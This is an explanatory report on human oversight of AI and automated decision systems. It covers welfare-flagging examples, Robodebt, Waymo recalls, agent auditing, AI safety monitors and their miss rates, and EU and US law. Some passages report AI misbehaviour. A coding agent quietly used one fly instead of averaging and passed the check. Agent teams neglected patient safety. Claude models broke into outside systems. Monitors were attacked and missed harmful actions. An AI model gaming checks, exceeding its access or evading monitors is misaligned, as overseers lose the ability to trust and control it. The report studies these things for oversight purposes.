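Suppose a mother asks in September why the agency held her payment in March. To answer her, the agency needs the documents, score and reason for the flag as the caseworker saw them in March. It can't rely on her current file, because if she sent in more payslips in April, the caseworker's March decision would look careless when it was reasonable. The agency also needs the model's version, cut-off and inputs, and the caseworker's decision, the reason for it and the time spent on the file.

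GAO's traceability practice (4.3) deals mainly with a second kind of record, the log of faults and corrections for the whole system. The log should also show how often the organisation updated the system and why. For the restriction on varying income, the agency would record the figures that prompted it, who ordered it, when it took effect, which applications it covered and the same figures afterwards.

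The two kinds of record are most useful together. If each case carries a version number, the agency can list everyone a faulty version affected instead of guessing whose cases to reopen.

A log should also record containment separately from correction, or readers can mistake a temporary measure for a permanent one. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, made this distinction when the robotaxi company Waymo recalled cars because of flooded roads. Its record lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy, which Waymo had applied to every affected car by 20 April 2026. NHTSA then required an amended report describing the final remedy.

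Organisations may also need to prove what they told a regulator. In 2023, California suspended the driverless operations of another robotaxi company, Cruise. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had left out footage of a car's later movements. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video several times, according to Transport Topics' *California Stops Cruise From Operating Without Drivers*. A shared log of what each side sent and received would have made the dispute easier to settle.

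These records contain a lot of personal data, so an agency has good reason to delete them eventually, but it should keep them at least until the deadline for appeals has passed.

### Appeals as a remedy and a signal

An appeal lets one person get a wrong decision changed, and it gives overseers a case that someone has examined closely. Its value as a remedy depends on speed. If a payment is held for five weeks and the appeal takes eight, winning comes too late to help with rent due during the hold.

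Suppose 30 flagged families appeal in a month and 24 of them win. The agency could truthfully report 24 successful appeals out of 20,000 applications, or about one in 800. Yet it wrongly flagged 1,235 families, and only 2% of them won an appeal. The rest may not have known that a model had flagged them, or may have found it easier to wait, since people in the worst trouble often have the least time and energy for paperwork.

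The 80% success rate is a better warning, but it does not measure the model's errors either, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The true share of wrong flags is 62%.

It is more useful to know why appeals succeed than how many do. If three seasonal workers win appeals in the same month, an analyst should check every flagged applicant whose income varies, and would soon find the other 522. The agency then has to correct those cases without waiting for people to appeal.

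### Robodebt: warnings without a correction

Australia's Robodebt scheme was automated but did not use AI. It began in 2015 and tried to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's income evenly over a period. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no work and properly claimed benefits. The scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful, according to a summary of the inquiry by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

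Officials had warning of the legal problem before the scheme started. In January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services repeatedly told the department developing the scheme that the law would have to change, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The minister signed a document that mentioned this possibility, but the commission found that the proposal that later went to Cabinet was misleading.

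More warnings came after the letters went out. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging and several inquiries by oversight bodies, none of which stopped the scheme. A tribunal could overturn an individual debt, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes. Many recipients never reached a tribunal because disadvantage, disability or distress kept them from answering the letters. Staff were supposed to exclude some vulnerable people from the scheme, but the markers on those people's files often lapsed.

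The government closed the scheme in 2020, after a Federal Court ruling and the threat of a class action. It agreed to repay about A$746 million to 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and to write off about A$1.75 billion in debts, according to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

The people running the scheme had been told what was wrong, but no one had a duty to act, so better detection would not have helped much. Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this. Tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues should reach senior officials, and managers should have a process for reviewing and answering feedback from frontline staff. Officials should finalise draft legal advice within three months or document why they have not. The agency should not pursue a debt while the person disputes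 it, unless a law expressly allows this.

These remedies come from one extreme failure, and the commission could not test them. They also depend on senior officials wanting to hear bad news. A rule that automatically suspends a practice after, say, three tribunal losses on the same ground would depend less on those officials.

### Waymo: restricting part of a service

Waymo responded more quickly when its cars entered closed freeway lanes, but the correction did not last. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's own chronology. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the next day, without waiting for its Safety Board, which decided on a recall on 8 June.

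Waymo concluded that the cars had failed to recognise construction zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It updated the software to address both faults and to make cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Another car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the agency noted the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and said the bar would stay until Waymo demonstrated an effective correction.

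Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although California has no authority there. It continued to carry passengers on city streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It also filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns how cars respond to police directing traffic at intersections, and Waymo had completed that update on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo has suspended freeway rides while it works on the remedy.

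The restriction matches the scope of the fault. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is a reason to let it keep driving in cities. But that figure is an average over all its driving, so it is weak evidence about the danger to a road worker in a closed lane. Nobody was hurt in these freeway incidents, so the company and the state were able to act on near misses.

They could have acted sooner. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after a single cluster of incidents, but in the autumn its cars were still on freeways after eight incidents in just over five weeks. An incident that recurs after a correction is also evidence that the correction failed, so it should take fewer incidents to stop a service the second time.

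A short period without incidents will not prove that the next correction works. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. If incidents kept occurring independently at that rate, there would be a 5% chance of none in two weeks of normal driving. Waymo's incidents came in clusters, so two weeks without one would be weaker evidence than this 5% figure suggests.

NHTSA is asking a similar question about school buses. In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo identified the incident through its own monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and later updated its software. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed, because most known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving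 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Expanding or retiring a system

Suppose the benefits agency had not yet found the fault in its model and wanted to use the model in a farming region, where 30% of legitimate applicants have varying income. If the model wrongly flagged 42% of these applicants and 4% of the others, the false positive rate there would be 15.4%, more than double the current 6.5%.

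Under practice 4.5, GAO asks which evaluations an organisation used to decide on expansion, and whether they identified conditions under which the system should not expand. Before expanding its system to a new region, the agency could require a month's trial that uses the region's own applications but does not affect payments, and a false positive rate below 5% in every large group. It should also have enough caseworkers in the region to investigate the flags. Waymo similarly enters new cities through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

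Under practice 4.4, on retirement, GAO asks whether the organisation still needs the system and how it compares with the alternatives, since laws, budgets and risks change. The agency can work out one condition for retirement in advance. By the reasoning that set the cut-off, the model does more harm than good once its precision falls below 25% if a wrong flag does $300 of harm, or below 40% if it does $600. The agency could decide to retire the model if precision stayed below the limit for three months after a correction.

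Without such a condition, the agency can always find a reason to try one more correction, especially after paying for several. The comparison should also include simpler methods. If a short list of rules found nearly as many irregular applications with fewer wrong flags, the agency could retire the model even if it still met all its thresholds.

GAO also asks whether the organisation has a procedure for retiring the system. The benefits agency would have to decide how caseworkers will choose applications to investigate without the model, and would have to finish or drop the investigations that caseworkers had opened because of the model's last flags. It would also need to keep the final version of the model and its records, because applicants could still appeal against decisions the model had influenced.

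## Overseeing language models and AI agents

The benefits model either flags an application or doesn't, and an investigation can show whether it was right. Suppose the agency adds an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. The agent runs on a language model, which generates text. For each application, the agent reads the documents, asks for missing ones, updates the record and writes to the applicant.

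There is more than one acceptable way to word a decision letter, and an accurate letter can still be so confusing that the applicant misses a deadline. The agency therefore has to define an acceptable letter before it can count bad ones. It might require each letter to give the reason for the decision, explain how to appeal and avoid asking for documents the applicant has already sent.

The agent also takes far more actions than people can review. If it takes 40 actions per application, it takes 800,000 a month, and ten caseworkers who did nothing else would have under six seconds to check each one. Small error rates add up over the 40 actions. If each action had an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, about 18% of applications (1 − 0.995⁴⁰) would contain at least one mistake.

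Some harm can be seen only by looking at several steps together. An agent handling a family's claim might fail to match a payslip because of a misspelt name, record the payslip as missing, send a reminder and close the claim when nothing arrives. Every step except the failed match follows the rules, but the family loses its claim despite having sent everything on time.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

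In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh trace such failures to a gap between the user's goal, the agent's plan and the agent's actions. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary lab tasks in a way scientists would accept. The team ran agents on repeatable tasks, then examined the results and the records of the agents' actions.

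According to Passi and Singh, users need four things to oversee an agent effectively: knowledge of what it can do and how it fails, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and the ability to intervene in time. This list splits what Sterz and colleagues called epistemic access into knowledge and observation, and leaves out the overseer's motivation. Passi and Singh found that builders tend to provide for intervention and sometimes control, because adding an approval prompt is easier than designing a usable account of the agent's work. However, the ability to intervene is of little use to users who can't tell when they should.

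They apply these components to three practices, the most common of which is auditing the work afterwards. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group. It used only one fly instead. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed, and the team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps.

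However, reviewing every step takes too long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour. If every application produced a record that long, the benefits agency would need 10,000 hours a month to read them all. Asking the agent to explain its actions is a poor substitute, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

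Real-time monitoring can stop a mistake before it spreads, but the overseer has to interpret the records while the agent is still adding to them. Passi and Singh recommend showing the overseer a few informative cues instead of the full record. One example of such a cue is the laboratory's lead researcher's plot of a fly's two front legs, which should move alternately if the analysis is still tracking a walking fly. Even a good cue misses some errors. If the agent confused a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one, every label could shift by a video frame and the plot would still look plausible. The researcher was checking results, not watching an agent live, so the example shows what a monitor could display rather than how well live monitoring works.

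Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The agency could let the agent draft letters but not close claims. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, regardless of its capabilities. It is hard to decide how much to specify. The laboratory's agents had to guess at the method when instructions were sparse, but by the time the scientists had written very detailed instructions, they had already done much of the thinking. In one small experiment, the agent also cost more to run with very detailed instructions, though it did slightly better.

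The study covers few cases and does not measure how often agents fail or how many failures each practice catches. Its advice is still practical. Organisations should decide who may halt an agent, revoke its access or demand a rerun, give those people time for the work, and secure access to the vendor's records before something goes wrong.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When Anthropic collected the first data, in late 2025 and early 2026, the default settings required users to approve each action that could change something. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (single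 stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical about the same figures because experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still let 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Not every interruption is a sign of vigilance, either. About 32% supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

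People were less involved in agents' work on harder tasks. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A Claude model made these estimates and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only when the agent is unsure enough to ask.

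Whether requiring fewer human approvals weakens oversight depends on how many errors people were catching when asked to approve actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

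The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, which is consistent with approving by habit, although most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan, but the higher rejection rate suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with many small ones.

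Dropping routine approvals may therefore lose little protection if something better replaces them. The usage data do not show that watching an agent and interrupting it is better, because nobody measured how many harmful actions users caught that way.

The benefits agency could reserve human approval for actions that it cannot undo. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's customer data appeared irreversible, but sending a letter is irreversible, and the agency's AI agent sends at least 20,000 letters a month. At five minutes each, approving them would take about 1,670 hours a month, and the caseworkers have 1,300. The caseworkers could approve every claim closure, where a mistake does the most harm, but the agency would need another way to check the letters.

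### AI models as first-line monitors

Organisations usually have a second AI model check the agent's work. The organisation writes a policy, and the second model scores each output or action against it and passes doubtful cases to a person to handle. The organisation regularly compares the model's judgements with human ones.

Claude Code's "auto mode" works this way, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The mode has been the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans since August 2026. Its policy has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as deleting data irreversibly or sending it outside the organisation, as well as a list of exceptions and a description of what the user trusts. Low-risk actions such as reading a file skip the monitor. For the rest, a quick filter checks whether to allow the action, and a slower stage reasons through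 anything the filter would block. The monitor is given the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that it judges what the agent did. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person decides.

| | Harmless real actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real unauthorised actions missed (of 52) | Simulated data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
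| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most false alarms but lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. The 17% is the most realistic measure of what the monitor misses but also the least precise, because it is based on only 52 cases and the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the monitor where the stakes are high.

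Suppose one in 1,000 of the benefits agency's 800,000 monthly actions is harmful, and the monitor performs as in the table. With both stages, it would block about 660 harmful actions, miss about 140 and wrongly block about 3,200 harmless ones. Only 17% of the blocked actions would be harmful, but caseworkers could review them all in about 320 hours a month at five minutes each. The quick filter alone would miss fewer harmful actions, but reviewing its blocks would take 5,700 hours a month.

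Later results look better. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The results do not include how often the testers or the monitor blocked harmless commands, though, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Apollo Research, a UK safety company, built attacks to find the monitor's weaknesses. The monitor missed 12% of attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

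### Comparing the monitor with people

The benefits agency could check a monitor for its letters by having a caseworker label a random sample of 500 letters without seeing the monitor's results. Seeing them might sway the caseworker through automation bias.

| | Caseworker: unacceptable | Caseworker: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor: unacceptable | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Monitor: acceptable | 15 | 435 | 450 |
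| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

They agree on 465 letters, or 93%. That sounds impressive, but a monitor that passed every letter would agree with the caseworker 91% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The monitor rejects 10% of letters and the caseworker 9%. If their judgements were unrelated, they would both reject 0.9% of letters (0.10 × 0.09) and both accept 81.9% (0.90 × 0.91), so they would agree on 82.8% by chance. They actually agree on 93%, which gives a kappa of (0.93 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0, which the monitor that passes everything scores, means no more agreement than chance.

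With 500 letters, the margin of error for kappa is about 0.13 either way. The agency should also look at the table, since kappa treats both kinds of disagreement alike. If the caseworker is right, the monitor misses a third of the unacceptable letters (15 of 45), and 40% of its rejections are wrong.

But the caseworker may be wrong. In Anthropic's experiment, the tester and the monitor both blocked the dangerous command in 137 cases, only the monitor did in 800, only the tester did in 6, and neither did in 110. They agreed in 23.5% of cases, against 21.6% expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.02). The monitor was the better judge, but anyone who treated the testers' choices as ground truth would have rejected it.

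The agency therefore needs careful labels, made by people who have time to read the whole file. It should also have a second person review some of the letters blind. If two caseworkers agree with a kappa of only 0.6, the policy is probably too vague for anyone to apply consistently, and the agency should rewrite it before blaming the monitor. The agency should repeat the comparison whenever the monitor, the agent or the policy changes. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues describes how to balance automated monitoring against human checks as an open question.

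A monitor can also stop covering part of the work without anybody noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier in its work on chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. The benefits agency could guard against this by sending a few letters with planted faults through the monitor every night, and by checking that the monitor scored as many letters as the agent sent.

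### Learning from use without reading everyone's files

A monitor checks for problems already described in a policy. To learn what else people use a system for, an organisation can have a model label each conversation or action, group similar ones and show analysts only the totals. Anthropic used a similar privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. In its study of agent autonomy, it excluded groups with too few actions or customers.

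The benefits agency might learn from such a summary, without any analyst reading an applicant's file, that 300 letters in a month asked seasonal workers for payslips they had already sent. However, the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare events, and the rarest may be the most harmful. Anthropic's analysts also couldn't check the model's labels against the underlying data, and they couldn't always tell real actions from tests. Summaries are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for establishing that nothing is wrong.

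### When a team of agents leaves safety to someone else

Organisations increasingly split large tasks among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, Claude models built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

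The agents were instructed to produce software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both requirements was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Adding $500 for each of the other 73 patients brought the average to at least $1,445. The share of cases caught therefore showed how far the agents put safety before cost.

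Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two other models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents did 24 points better than teams, but only 4 points better after the researchers controlled statistically for those three behaviours. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the figures do not prove that diffusion caused the gap.

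The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to name one coding agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any file, and to write a safety specification for everyone. This raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points and the specification alone added 15, though both effects varied between models. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviews focused on safety.

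The evidence from a second task was weaker. When teams built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, naming a lead made no clear difference on its own. The lead and document together added 8.5 points, less than the single agent's advantage of 12.4. Diffusion of responsibility explained little of that advantage. Anthropic supported the research and made all the models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

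The hiring exercise at the Dagstuhl seminar showed that human overseers can leave work to one another in the same way. If the benefits agency uses one agent to read documents, another to update records and a third to write letters, it should name a person to follow a random sample of applications from the first document to the final payment. An AI agent acting as safety lead could help, but it runs on the same kind of model as the agents it checks and may miss the same problems.

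### An outside check on Anthropic's monitoring

Most of the evidence about Anthropic's monitors comes from Anthropic, which sells the product they protect. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its staff's use of Claude and the limitations of that monitoring. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions.

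In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The check was itself limited, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, although the reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. Anthropic shared extensive additional data in November for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was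 low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Preparing for an outside check can also reveal what an internal one missed. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler filter picked out, and found no other incidents as serious.

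## Laws and government rules that require human oversight

GAO's framework is voluntary, but laws can make human oversight mandatory. The broadest law on human oversight is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024.

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are part of products, such as medical devices, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

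### Who must do what under the AI Act

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. If the benefits agency were in the EU and had bought its model, the vendor would be the provider and the agency would be the deployer. If the agency had built the model itself, it would be both.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
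|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people with authority, monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse evidence of how the system performs throughout its life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, investigate them and correct the cause |

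According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, override them and stop the system safely. The measures a provider must take depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

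*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but not the overseer's motivation. For example, an agency could give its caseworkers full authority to clear an AI system's flags but discourage them from using it by promoting those who clear the fewest.

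Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months is short for a benefits agency. If a mother asks in late September why the agency held her payment in early March, the agency may already have deleted the log, unless another law required it to keep the log longer.

According to the law firm CMS's summary, Article 72 requires the provider to check continuously that the system still complies with the Act and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. A vendor can't do this alone, because the agency has the findings that show which flags were wrong. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to pass relevant information back to the provider.

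Serious incidents under Article 73 include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers must generally report an incident within 15 days, but within ten days after a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, for example by retraining a faulty model.

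These deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. That works for a crash or a death, but discrimination may show up only in aggregate data. Suppose the benefits model's wrong flags in Group B amounted to unlawful discrimination. An agency that compared the two groups every month would soon have something to report, but one that never compared them might never become aware of the discrimination.

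### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
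| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Systems on the market or in use before those dates | Only when their design changes significantly |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A city that starts using a welfare model in November 2027 and does not change the model's design could therefore run it until August 2030 without the Act requiring effective oversight.

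It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 apply. They are in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone, and *Article 73*, an unofficial guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that article came into force on 2 August 2026. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Providers therefore probably do not have to report on high-risk systems before then.

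Organisations also have little detail to work from. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers, once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

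The Commission has issued drafts of other documents, including guidance on reporting serious incidents, guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. It has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template. The amendments also require it to write guidelines on Article 26, which could settle what "necessary support" means.

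Overseers often do not know who belongs to which group. One amendment helps by allowing, but not requiring, deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only when it is strictly necessary and other data would not work, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. They also may not give outside parties access to the data, so an outside investigator would still have to ask the agency to run the tests and return totals, as Amsterdam did.

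### Decisions made solely by machine

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied to many of these systems since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

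Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

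Courts have applied Article 22 of the GDPR strictly. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had linked to fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was not much more than symbolic. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having another organisation make the final decision.

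If the benefits agency were in the EU, each automatic hold would probably be a solely automated decision with a significant effect, and the agency would need a law authorising it. The five-minute check before each hold could mean that the decision was no longer solely automated. Caseworkers who overturned 38% of flags would clearly be influencing the result. But they would also influence it if they chose which flags to overturn at random, so passing Article 22's test for human involvement wouldn't show that they review flags well.

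In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate significant decisions, which would make it read more like a permission than a right.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration and kept much of its structure. National security systems are exempt.

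The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include effects on a person's civil liberties, health, job, housing or access to government services. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Unlike Article 22, the memorandum does not let an agency avoid the rules by adding a reviewer.

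| Minimum practice | What it would mean for the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Test before deployment | Try the model on realistic applications |
| Assess the impact | Write down the purpose, expected benefit, data quality and risks, and have someone outside the project review them |
| Monitor continuously | Look for falling performance, changed conditions and possible violations of civil rights or privacy law |
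| Train and assess operators | Make sure caseworkers can interpret flags and act on them |
| Provide human oversight and accountability | Give people suitable means to intervene and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe |
| Offer remedies or appeals | Give affected applicants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| Consult users and the public | Ask caseworkers and claimants about the system, and use what they say |

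An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system only if the officer finds in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and publish a summary of them with the reasons. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt if the officer certifies them, though the agency should still follow the practices where it can.

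The grounds for a waiver are reasonable in principle. For instance, telling each person under investigation how a fraud model works could help people evade it. But the chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and an official under pressure could interpret "unacceptable impediment" too broadly.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. As of late 2026, outsiders can follow their progress mainly through the waiver summaries and the annual lists of AI uses, both of which agencies write themselves. An entry stating that a system has human oversight is evidence that an official considered the question, but it does not show whether the overseers catch problems.

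### How federal policy on bias changed in 2025

The earlier OMB memorandum, M-24-10, required agencies to assess how AI that affected people's rights treated different groups, and to reduce unlawful discrimination and harmful disparities. M-25-21 dropped the separate equity requirements but still directs agencies to monitor for effects that may violate civil rights law.

Three weeks later, on 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. Under this doctrine, a practice that appears neutral can be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The order required agencies to give low priority to enforcing the doctrine and to begin removing it from federal regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its own rules for organisations that receive federal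 funding.

According to the order, the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and so pushes employers and others to take race into account to protect themselves. Defenders reply that it lets people challenge unjustified barriers that they otherwise could not, because intent is hard to prove. They consider this especially important for algorithms, which have no intent. Both arguments are about when a disparity should create legal liability, not whether an agency should know about it. The order cannot repeal statutes, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue on that basis.

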